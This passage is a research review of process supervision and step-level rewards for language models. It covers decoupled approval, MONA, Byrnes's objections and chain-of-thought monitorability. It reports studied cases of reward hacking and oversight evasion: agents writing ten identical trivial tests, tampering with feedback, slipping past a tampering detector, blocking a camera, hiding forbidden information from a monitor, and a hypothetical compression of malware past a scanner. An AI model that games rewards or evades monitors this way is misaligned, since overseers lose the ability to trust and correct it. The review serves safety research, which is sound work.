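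Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues haven't yet used their verifier to train a model that writes proofs, but DeepSeek has trained such a model with its own verifier. In late 2025 Zhihong Shao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on R1, published DeepSeekMath-V2, which aims for "self-verifiable" reasoning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe it as using a learned proof verifier to train models that write proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek had avoided learned rewards for problems with answers, but it adopted one for proofs, where it had no answer key. The risk it had described for PRMs applies here too, since the model can be rewarded for a flawed proof that the verifier accepts.

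### Program checks around an unchanged model

In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Vishvesh Bhat of CoreThink AI describes a system that learns a program arranging small components around a language model. The system also trains some helper models for single jobs. Ordinary code can check, for example, that a task-ordering component returns the same tasks in an order that respects their dependencies. The language model's weights never change, so it can't learn to exploit these checks.

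The search still ranks candidate programs by how well their final output matches the correct one, for instance by how many tests the code passes, while the step checks reject invalid candidates and locate failures. In one experiment, Bhat kept the rules on which components can fit together but chose programs at random from those the rules allowed. The median program scored 17.5%, compared with 65.6% when the search could use the final results.

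Bhat reports an average lead of 27.8 points over three published models trained with reinforcement learning. However, the system's base model alone scored about nine points higher than those three on average. A fairer comparison is between two systems built on versions of the same model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Bhat's system solved 70.0% of simulated airline customer service tasks, and the one trained with reinforcement learning solved 60.0%. On retail customer service tasks, they solved 72.8% and 67.8%. Bhat's system also used additional models with up to 27 billion parameters.

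### How much step rewards add

The table compares the systems by what judges the steps, what earns the reward, and how much they outperformed systems trained on final results alone.

| System | Source of step labels or checks | What earns the reward | Gain over final results alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScalePRM | Majority vote of 16 checks by a language model | The verdict on the whole solution | 3.5 points |
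| RL Tango | Answer key, through a verifier trained alongside the policy | The verdict and, with less weight, the steps | About 4 points over ScalePRM's answer-key run, but with separately trained models |
| VeriGate | An existing PRM | Right answers, or step scores if every answer is wrong | About 20% and 12%, for two model sizes |
| LeanPRM | Lean, with a language model to sort the failures | Nothing yet, since no policy has trained on it | Not measured |
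| Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards | Ordinary code | Correct final output, with checks to reject bad steps | 10 and 5 points in the closest match |

The first three systems trained policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on problems with an answer key. DeepSeek's experience came from models of up to 671 billion parameters and far longer training. The small-scale gains may not hold at that size, which none of the three teams tested.

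Step rewards should matter most for tasks such as proofs, open-ended writing and advice, which have poor outcome measures or none. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up reinforcement learning for tasks without a reliable reward remains an open problem. ScalePRM needs no answer key and could in principle be used for some of these tasks, but Rahman and colleagues tested it only on maths, where they could measure whether it worked.

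## When a step reward keeps the safety properties of approval

Besides accuracy, safety was a reason to supervise steps. Both studies that compared process and outcome supervision on maths argued that process supervision was safer, but neither tested this.

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues argued that rating each action separately removes the incentive to tamper. They also considered keeping the outcome measure, watching for tampering and penalising it, but this works only for tampering that people can detect. They doubted that anyone could tell whether an assistant had gradually shifted its users' preferences, so developers would fix the obvious cases and miss subtle ones like this.

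In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues made the broader claim that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it directly rewards a good chain of thought, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour, which a model can learn to exploit. They also claimed that process supervision has a negative *alignment tax*. The alignment tax is the performance developers lose by using a safer method, and in their experiments the process-supervised reward model led to more correct answers than the outcome-supervised one.

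Both arguments depend on conditions that a step reward doesn't guarantee. An action may corrupt its own rating. An early step may get credit for a later step it helped to rig. And if the steps are written reasoning, the text may not show how the model reached its answer.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Suppose an agent can press a button that adds points to the next rating it receives. Training on the immediate rating alone (γ = 0) doesn't remove the incentive to press it, because the press raises that rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that the overseer rate a different action from the one the agent takes.

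At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer to rate how good the other would be in the same situation. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating. The method builds on Christiano's 2014 proposal, in which the overseer could also rate actions the agent didn't take. The 2020 paper adds a rule for choosing which action to rate, and a proof.

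A simpler protection would be for a person to score every action before the agent takes it. Even an action that tampers with the feedback couldn't corrupt its own score, but someone would have to be available at every step. With decoupled approval, the overseer can give feedback later.

In a simple example, an agent can choose between two actions, *work*, which has a true approval of 1, and *button*, which has a true approval of 0. Pressing the button adds 5 to any rating that comes in. If the agent gets ratings for the action it takes, work earns 1 and the button earns 5, so the agent learns to press the button.

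Under decoupled approval, let *p* be the policy's probability of choosing work. There are four cases.

| Action taken | Action rated | Probability | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | p² | 1 |
| Work | Button | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Button | Work | p(1 − p) | 6 |
| Button | Button | (1 − p)² | 5 |

The average rating for each action is therefore

work: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 6 = 1 + 5(1 − p)

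button: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5(1 − p)

Both averages contain the same bonus, 5(1 − p), so work stays ahead by exactly 1, which is the true difference.

It remains to check that training follows this difference. In a *policy gradient* method, a number θ sets the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Each update moves θ by the rating times the slope of the logarithm of the rated action's probability. That slope is 1 − p for work and −p for the button, so the average update is proportional to

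p(1 − p)[1 + 5(1 − p)] − (1 − p)p[5(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

This update is always positive, so work becomes more likely. Honest ratings would give exactly the same update. If the agent instead got ratings for the action it took, the average update would be p(1 − p)(1 − 5), or −4p(1 − p), and work would become less likely.

The bonus cancels because it depends only on the action taken, which the policy draws independently of the action rated. The same argument works for any number of actions and any size of bonus. The overseer doesn't need to know that the button tampers with anything, as long as they don't prefer pressing it. But the result holds only on average, and a single update still goes the wrong way whenever the agent both presses the button and asks about it.

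### When tampering favours one action

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues considered too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call *self-aggrandising* actions, which raise only their own ratings.

Suppose pressing the button adds 5 to ratings of the button and nothing to ratings of work. Work then averages 1 and the button still averages 5(1 − p), so the average update is proportional to

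p(1 − p)[1 − 5(1 − p)]

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. An agent that starts out pressing the button less than a fifth of the time learns to stop, and one that presses it more often learns to always press it. Christiano had found a similar split in his example of a hacked overseer, where either forecast of the agent's behaviour was self-fulfilling. The 2020 team suspected that decoupling would still work as long as self-aggrandising actions were rare enough, but left the proof to future work.

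Decoupling helps less with written reasoning. An overseer must read a step to rate it, so a misleading step can raise its own rating whether or not the policy continues from it. One policy fooled its verifier, ScalePRM, this way by adding easy, unrelated problems.

The method also needs overseers whose approval is accurate. Rating an action nobody took is harder than rating one with visible effects, because the overseer has to imagine what would have happened.

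### Apples and a movable score

The 2020 team tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the latest rating. The agent can change its own feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks.

The task was to collect apples, with small ones worth 1 point each and a large one worth 10. The large apple lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking it ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. The approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, not from people. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

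| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it, but most of the drop came from training on immediate approval. An agent trained this way tampered only when it happened to pass the blocks on its way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues warned that this result may not carry over to agents that choose larger actions, such as giving an instruction that another system carries out over many steps. One such action could set off a long sequence of tampering.

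In a second version of the experiment, which used Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. This required correcting for how often the agent asks about each action. Without that correction, tampering was 19%. The incentive to tamper therefore depends on the details of the learning algorithm, even when the overseer gives the same ratings.

The detector's failure supports the 2022 argument against penalising tampering. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But the agent trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering a shutdown in 46% of episodes.

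### MONA

Decoupling stops an action from improving its own rating by corrupting the feedback, but an agent can also use one action to prepare a gain from a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this a *multi-step reward hack*, an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and no single step is enough. They propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" as a remedy.

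Instead of maximising total reward, a MONA agent takes the action

a_i = argmax_a [r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)]

where s_i is the situation at step *i*, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training looks only one step ahead, so any longer-term planning has to come from the overseer's foresight. This is close to the 2014 decision rule, since Hugh's rating also took the expected consequences into account.

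The approval can come from a person, a reward model, a hand-written rule or even a research project that takes months. But it must not depend on what happened after the action, which rules out rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's.

The MONA paper uses a diagram of which events influence which to prove how its training method changes an agent's incentives. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could do better by setting that variable directly. In the diagram, it has one when arrows lead from its action, through the variable, to a reward that counts in training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts and each action influences everything after it, so the agent has a control incentive over all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count. Later situations influence only later rewards, so the agent has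 no control incentive over them.

A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. The proof also assumes that later events do not affect the current approval. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out before giving approval, the agent again has an incentive to control later events.

### Ten copies of the same test

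The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, on short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model, which stayed fixed during training, scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. This penalty was between 0.2 and 1 point on typical answers, so shortening a program could raise its reward considerably.

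Farquhar and colleagues told the model to be a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved these problems too well to leave room for learning. They trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, ten times each. Both methods used the same rewards for the tests and the code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also counted toward the step in which the model wrote the tests.

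After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. On a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. Every test was valid and correct, and the program passed them all. Later in training, its programs usually returned a constant. For the sorting problem, the MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but it did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

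This comparison matters for the maths studies because the ordinary agent also received a reward for each step. It cheated because its first step earned credit for the reward on its second. Rewarding each step is therefore not enough for the 2022 argument to hold, because no step can earn credit for later ones either. Uesato's team met this extra condition in its own PRM training, but VeriGate doesn't.

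In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to pass forbidden information from one step to the next without a monitor detecting it, but training with MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

For longer sequences of actions, the team used a toy grid world of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera watched it and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

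If the honest route took 8 moves and the dishonest one 25 (illustrative figures), they would earn 0.92 and 1.75 respectively, so an agent that plans for total reward blocks the camera. With MONA, the approval came from a policy that solved the task as the designers intended, and the agent learned to push in one box and stop. Cheating became more common when the agent could plan further ahead.

One run also began with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many updates as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

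Poor approval made the agent worse at the task. When the team added random errors to the ratings, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do well, but at least one planning horizon still gave good results without cheating. The original approval was unusually good because the researchers computed it from a policy that already behaved correctly. They also designed all three environments to make cheating possible. They left out a fourth, in which two agents bid in auctions, because ordinary reinforcement learning didn't settle on a cheating strategy there.

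### Approval that waits for the result

The most useful negative result concerns approval based on outcomes. A frozen model finished the task from the agent's first step, and its result served as the approval in place of an overseer's judgement. The agent being trained could no longer cooperate with its future self, but it quickly learned to write a first step that led the frozen model to carry out the rest of the hack.

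Rollout labels work the same way. In maths the harm may be small, because the completer can hardly reach the right answer by deceiving anyone. But in a task where a bad action can produce a good score, a policy trained on these labels would have the same incentive as the agent in this experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval by safety. The safest overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but they reject any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, because it's easier to judge a plan than to make one. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, would allow more plans but bring new risks. Traders might notice that an action exploits a flaw in the scoring, correctly bet that it will score well, and so cause the overseer to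 approve it. The least safe overseer plays out the task and passes on the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What MONA costs

An agent that doesn't learn from results will miss good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because nobody would have approved of it. Arthur faced the same limit with his queen sacrifice.

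An agent trained with MONA can still outperform the expert it learns from. If the approval for an action is the total reward an expert would be expected to earn afterward, the agent compares actions by their immediate reward plus that approval. The expert's own choice is among the options, so the agent does at least as well as the expert, and better whenever the expert's choice wasn't the best. If the expert acted optimally, the agent would too. Real overseers can only estimate these values, so the results show what is possible rather than what developers should expect.

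Designers also have to choose how much counts as one step. MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a step, such as a program that checks which test it is facing and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that people can judge accurately, but for a very capable system that step might be extremely short. An agent trained with MONA could also still cheat over several steps, either because it stumbles on a hack whose first step looks good on its own or because it may have acquired the tendency before reinforcement learning began.

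Given these drawbacks, the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. It advised developers to monitor for reward hacking and fix what they found, and to turn to MONA when they could no longer trust their monitors. The team's example is an agent trained to make money that discovers it can extort people by emailing malware. A scanner on outgoing messages would probably catch this. If developers then used the scanner as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the malware until the scanner missed it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the file wouldn't make the action look better to the overseer.

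### Byrnes's objections

In *Thoughts on process based supervision*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the main safety claim for a similar scheme, put forward by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy. The scheme's key rule is never to pass a training signal back through a period in which the system acted in the real world and saw the consequences. Byrnes thinks that under this rule, if a system happened to gain some money or influence, the success wouldn't train it to seek more.

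He doubts that it solves the harder problem of a system that already wants something dangerous. A system might think for five hours before proposing an email, and the scheme doesn't limit or inspect that thinking. Predicting what will actually happen helps the system write proposals that auditors like, because the auditors' expectations are partly right. The system may therefore come to care about the future itself. Caring about the future would improve its ratings during training, so even one-step rewards would reinforce it. A capable system could later find that its own aims conflicted with what the auditors would approve, and by then a low rating might come too late.

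The control-incentive theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it covers what training rewards, not what the trained system ends up wanting. Farquhar and colleagues concede this. Byrnes acknowledges that his argument rests on his own expectations about how advanced AI will work, and no experiment described here tests it.

Byrnes's other objection is that judging each step could take the auditor too much work. An agent rewarded only for approval of each step is like an employee who believes, each time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press send, and that their boss will then judge the email and send them to heaven or hell. The employee doesn't care whether the project succeeds. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier how it tempers the steel in its bolts. That might be an excellent idea, but the auditor would have to recognise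 it among a thousand or a million similar proposals, which could take nearly as much work as designing the aeroplane.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain its reasons, but they note that this can make single-step hacking more likely. Byrnes also expects explanations to turn gradually into manipulation, and into disinformation where auditors can't check the facts. How much performance MONA gives up in practice therefore depends on whether an overseer can get enough context without relying on the agent for it. Amplification was one attempt to provide that context.

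Lightman's team claimed a negative alignment tax, while Byrnes expects a very high one. The claims conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's reward model only selected answers to maths problems, and people could check each step quickly. Byrnes allows that the tax may be zero or negative for today's systems, but he expects it to rise once AI systems know much more about a project than the people auditing it.

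### Should training reward the written reasoning?

The claim that process supervision is "inherently safer" also depends on the model's written steps matching its internal reasoning, which they may not, because the reward is based only on what the model writes. Penalising certain thoughts in the text can teach a model to stop writing them down without changing what it does.

This concern has become more important because safety researchers now want to use the reasoning as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour, so that developers can block or review it. The reasoning may reveal things that training rewards a model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If training also rewarded clean-looking reasoning, a monitor might lose that information.

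OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the current scale of leading models didn't seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

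In 2023 OpenAI presented rewarding the chain of thought as a benefit for alignment. It later published an investigation into the consequences of doing so by accident, after its graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) scored the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* counts the accident as bad news but mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the accidental grading hadn't damaged monitorability.

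The two positions are easier to reconcile for maths than for other tasks. In 2023 the chain of thought was the solution itself, and a person reading it wanted every line to be right. Reasoning models write their working separately from the answer, and monitoring requires that working to be candid, including about ideas the overseer would dislike. Rewarding steps that look good helps make the solution right line by line, but it may make the working less candid. DeepSeek drew a similar distinction by applying its helpfulness reward only to the final summary.

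### The proposals compared

The table applies these conditions to the main proposals. An answer of "no" is the safer one in every column.

| Proposal | Can an action corrupt its own rating? | Does a step get credit for later rewards? | Do ratings use observed results? | Does the safety argument rely on written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents (2014) | Not by acting, if the overseer rates the action as if it hadn't happened, but its description could mislead | No | No | No |
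| Decoupled approval (2020) | No, if tampering raises all ratings equally | No | No | No |
| DeepMind's PRM, used in training (2022) | Yes, by misleading the PRM | No | Not by design | Yes |
| OpenAI's PRM (2023) | Untested, since it trained no policy | Untested | Not by design | Yes |
| Rollout labels, used as rewards | Yes, by misleading the reward model | Yes, through the label | Yes | Yes |
| VeriGate (2026) | Yes, by misleading the PRM | Yes | Yes, when some answers in the group are right | Yes |
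| MONA (2025) | Yes, within a single step | No | No | No |

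## Who carried the idea, and how its stated purpose changed

People often say that process supervision began as a way to make AI safe and became a way to score higher on maths tests. This assumes a single line of influence from Christiano's 2014 essay to the reward models that grade reasoning steps. Anyone can check each link in that line, because researchers credit earlier work in their references and acknowledgements.

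### From the 2014 essay to DeepMind's maths study

In their 2020 DeepMind paper on decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues cited Christiano's essay and two of its sequels, and described their method as "an instance of approval direction". They thanked Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah for extensive discussions. But they credited TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2008 framework for letting ordinary people train an agent quickly, with first showing that approval could work as feedback. They also used TAMER's approach as the baseline for testing decoupling.

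Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar were joint lead authors on the 2020 paper and, with Nate Kushman, on the 2022 comparison of process and outcome supervision. This time Uesato and colleagues didn't cite Christiano's essay. They referred readers to the 2020 paper for the formal argument about tampering, and called its decoupling algorithms "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback". The essay therefore reached the maths study indirectly, through Uesato and Kumar, who had helped turn it into an algorithm.

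Ought's post, which named the distinction, came out seven months before the maths study, but the two were not fully independent. Ought thanked Christiano and Uesato for discussions, and Uesato again for comments on a draft. The DeepMind team behind the maths study cited the post as a source of the framing, along with informal discussion in which Uesato had evidently taken part.

DeepMind's team also cited amplification and debate as ways to help people judge steps they couldn't otherwise follow. Team member Geoffrey Irving, together with Christiano and Dario Amodei, had proposed debate in 2018.

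Some work became part of this history only in 2022, when the DeepMind team described the book summaries by Wu and colleagues as process-based, though they came out before Ought's post. The team also listed related work that did not involve overseers. In 2015, Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas published Neural Programmer-Interpreters, networks that learn to imitate every step a program takes as it runs. The main rival at the time, the Neural Turing Machine, learned only from final answers. According to the DeepMind team, imitating the steps took more supervision but generalised better, so performance was already a reason to supervise steps a year after Christiano's essay.

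### Who worked on the OpenAI study

The link from DeepMind to OpenAI is just as direct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes its method as very similar to DeepMind's, cites Ought's post for the claim that process supervision is safer, and thanks Uesato for feedback. It does not cite the 2014 essay, the amplification paper, decoupled approval or the book summaries, though it does cite three papers on learning from people's preferences that Christiano co-authored. Someone tracing the idea back from OpenAI's references would have to go through the DeepMind study and the 2020 paper to reach approval-directed agents.

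A reference list doesn't include everything a team has heard or read. The OpenAI team included Jan Leike, who had worked with Christiano on the book-summary paper and on a 2017 paper about learning from human preferences. The DeepMind team had thanked Leike for discussions about decoupled approval. He could easily have brought the older argument to the OpenAI team.

But *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) lists Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Yura Burda and Karl Cobbe as its primary authors, not Leike. Cobbe and Kosaraju had led OpenAI's 2021 work on verifiers for school maths. In the 2021 paper, Cobbe and his colleagues thanked Burda and Harri Edwards, another author of the 2023 paper, for conversations about the work. John Schulman co-authored both papers. Judging by who did the work, the 2023 paper is mainly a sequel to the 2021 one.

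OpenAI was small enough that the same people often worked on both safety and maths. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano, Amodei and others in 2016. Kosaraju had worked on WebGPT, which Ought used as its example of a system between process and outcome supervision.

### The verifiers' own origin

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues proposed verifiers as a way to improve models' performance on school maths problems with less scaling. They plotted the share of problems solved against model size and extended the trend. On that trend, a model would need about 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They expected verifiers to help because checking a solution is generally easier than writing one.

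The verifier paper placed its method in a separate line of work. One predecessor was a system for writing stories with a person, which generated several continuations and ranked them by human readers' past preferences. Another group was training a model to generate and rank maths solutions at the same time. Neither the paper's abstract nor its conclusion mentions safety or alignment. The closest it comes is a hope that solutions in ordinary language would be easier for people to interpret and would reveal something about models' "internal monologues".

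The two lines of work came together at DeepMind in 2022, before OpenAI's study of process supervision. Uesato and colleagues took the problems and the outcome-trained reward model from OpenAI's verifier paper, the framing from Ought, and the safety argument from their own work on tampering. The lead authors also appear to come from both lines. Uesato and Kumar had worked on tampering, and their co-lead Kushman is very probably the N. Kushman who published a method for solving algebra word problems in 2014.

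### The reasons each team gave

The table sets out the reason with which each group opened, what it measured, and the further reasons it gave.

| Work | Opening reason | What the team measured | Further reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Training on a simple stand-in for a complex goal can cause poor performance or misaligned behaviour | Accuracy on five puzzles, against training on the right answers | Reaching tasks that people can't judge, and long-term safety |
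| Uesato and colleagues, 2020 | An agent may be able to influence all the feedback it learns from | Episodes with tampering, and task score | Safe methods should handle the same tasks at similar cost |
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | Language models struggle with maths that takes several steps | Share of problems solved | Verifiers gain more from extra data than ordinary training does |
| Ought, 2022 | Many important tasks have no measurable outcome, and AI could game the measures that exist | Nothing, since the post is an argument | The two aims eventually become one |
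| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Mistakes in reasoning are hard to detect and matter in fields such as education | Final-answer error and trace error | Human understanding, and no incentive to tamper |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023 | Models still make logical mistakes, so people need reliable ones | Correct final answers among the chosen solutions | Easier to interpret, safer, and more accurate as well |

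Safety research on this idea always aimed for good performance too. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a training signal on harder tasks, and the first was that it would let machine learning do new things. They judged amplification by whether it learned almost as fast as ordinary training. In 2020 the DeepMind team wanted its algorithms to solve the same tasks as existing ones with similar resources. People who cared mainly about safety had a reason to want accuracy as well, because a safe method that works much worse than its rivals won't be used much.

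The 2023 paper also mentions safety, though not in its abstract. The introduction lists advantages "relevant to AI alignment", and the conclusion expresses the hope that the published labels will encourage research on aligning language models. However, OpenAI left out trace error, the measure of faulty reasoning behind correct answers, which DeepMind had reported "from a safety perspective".

The danger described in the papers also changed. In 2018 Christiano's team imagined a system that maximises reported satisfaction by manipulating users into giving high ratings. In 2020 the decoupled-approval paper opened with a personal assistant that alters its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and in 2022 Uesato's team used almost the same example to explain tampering. I know of no clearer sign that these papers built on one another.

 

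The 2023 paper describes no such assistant. It warns in one sentence that models may learn to exploit the reward signal, but its main example of "misaligned behavior" is a model that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, by Lightman and his co-authors, similarly treats reducing hallucinations (confident mistakes) as a critical step towards aligned AI. A model that gets the right answer through faulty algebra isn't trying to influence anyone. Both problems are alignment failures in the broad sense, but a method that fixes the algebra won't necessarily prevent manipulation.

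The narrowing had already begun at DeepMind, as the team acknowledged. Its definition of process supervision covered any sequence of actions, but the only actions in its school maths problems were reasoning steps. The team used maths because it allowed a clean comparison, but acknowledged that maths problems were too limited for studying some safety questions. It also listed the argument about tampering among the motivations that nobody had yet tested.

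### The negative alignment tax

OpenAI's claim of a negative alignment tax was an attempt to show that accuracy and safety pointed the same way. As a formula:

alignment tax = performance of the less safe method − performance of the safer method

Competition pushes developers towards the less safe method if the alignment tax is positive, but a negative tax gives them a commercial reason to choose the safer one, whether or not they care about safety. In OpenAI's main comparison, on the MATH problems, the tax was −5.8 percentage points.

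*Let's Verify Step by Step* also tested both reward models on recent American exams, which its language models couldn't have seen in training. For each question, each reward model chose one of 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome-trained | Process-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
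| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process-trained model scored highest on all four exams and beat the outcome-trained model by 9.1 points overall. Part of that gap reflects the outcome-trained model's weakness, since it did worse than a simple majority vote on the three AP exams. The exams extend the evidence a little beyond maths, to chemistry and physics questions with definite answers.

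In DeepMind's results, the tax was close to zero. It was −0.7 points when the reward models only chose among solutions, and +0.2 points, or about three problems out of 1,319, when they also supplied the rewards for training the policy. Only the second comparison measures the tax on training with process feedback, rather than just using it to pick answers, and OpenAI did not run an equivalent experiment.

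The definition of the tax also leaves out the cost of the labels. The team reasonably argued that in subjects without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for a mistake anyway, so marking the first one takes little extra work. But in maths, OpenAI paid for hundreds of thousands of labels to improve accuracy on MATH problems, whose answers a program can check for almost nothing.

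The larger gap in the evidence concerns safety, because a negative alignment tax requires the method to be safer as well as perform better. OpenAI measured performance but relied on argument for safety, citing Ought's post and the DeepMind study among others. DeepMind's team had described its own safety argument as untested. In the announcement, Lightman and his co-authors qualified the claim of a negative tax with "at least in the math domain" and said that process supervision might prove both better and safer if the results generalised.

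Ought had a different reason to expect usefulness and safety to go together in the long run. It thought that developers who can train only on outcomes will eventually have either systems that can't do long-range work such as policy or powerful systems that pursue flawed measures. That argument concerns tasks without an answer key, while OpenAI's evidence comes from tasks that have one.

Relying on accuracy to spread a safer method is also a problem because developers who adopt process supervision for its accuracy have no reason to keep the parts that matter only for safety. They may get better results by replacing human labels with labels computed from final answers, or by giving early steps credit for later ones, but both changes remove properties that the safety argument depends on.

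### Six later papers

Six papers from 2024 to 2026 on step-level verifiers give a rough idea of which purpose researchers carried forward. The sample is informal and shows what each team measured, which may differ from what the team cared about.

| Paper | Main measure | Would it reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2024 | Right final answers | No |
| Setlur and colleagues, 2024 | Right final answers | No |
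| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Finding the first wrong step, and right final answers | Yes, through the first measure |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | The trained policy's right final answers | No, though the team also tested its verifier on finding wrong steps |
| VeriGate, 2026 | The trained policy's right final answers | No |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, 2026 | Labelling the steps of proofs, and choosing correct proofs | Yes |

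None of these measures concerns tampering, deception or what an overseer would approve of. Rahman's team and VeriGate discuss policies that exploit their reward models, which is close to the original worry, but they treat this as an obstacle to better results in maths. Setlur's team moved furthest from approval by tolerating incorrect steps that lead to the answer. Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's essay, could approve of a false start, but only if he expected it to help.

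### Did the purpose shift?

The individual researchers' records don't fit a simple shift in purpose from safety to accuracy. Uesato worked on tampering in 2020 and still gave it as a reason for process supervision in 2022. Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman gave no safety reason in a 2021 paper but gave several in a 2023 paper.

These years are better described as a merger of two research efforts than as a change of purpose within one. Researchers who wanted to use verifiers to solve more problems adopted the vocabulary, and some of the safety argument, of people who wanted agents to act only as an overseer would approve. Most later teams used the reward models and benchmarks, where progress is easy to measure, and had no particular need for the safety argument. As a result, the purpose associated with the term "process supervision" did change.

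Alongside the merger, the original purpose continued in a smaller line of work, from decoupled approval in 2020 to MONA in 2025. This work wasn't wholly separate, since the researchers who proposed decoupled approval also led DeepMind's maths study, and the MONA experiments used language models too.

This account is weakest on what happened inside OpenAI before the 2023 paper. The team may have taken up step labels as a safety proposal, perhaps through Leike or Uesato, and chosen maths as a convenient place to test it. In that case, safety was the original purpose and the write-up shifted the emphasis to accuracy. Alternatively, Cobbe's group may have been looking for a better verifier and found the safety argument afterwards, which would make accuracy the original purpose. The references and acknowledgements are compatible with both explanations.
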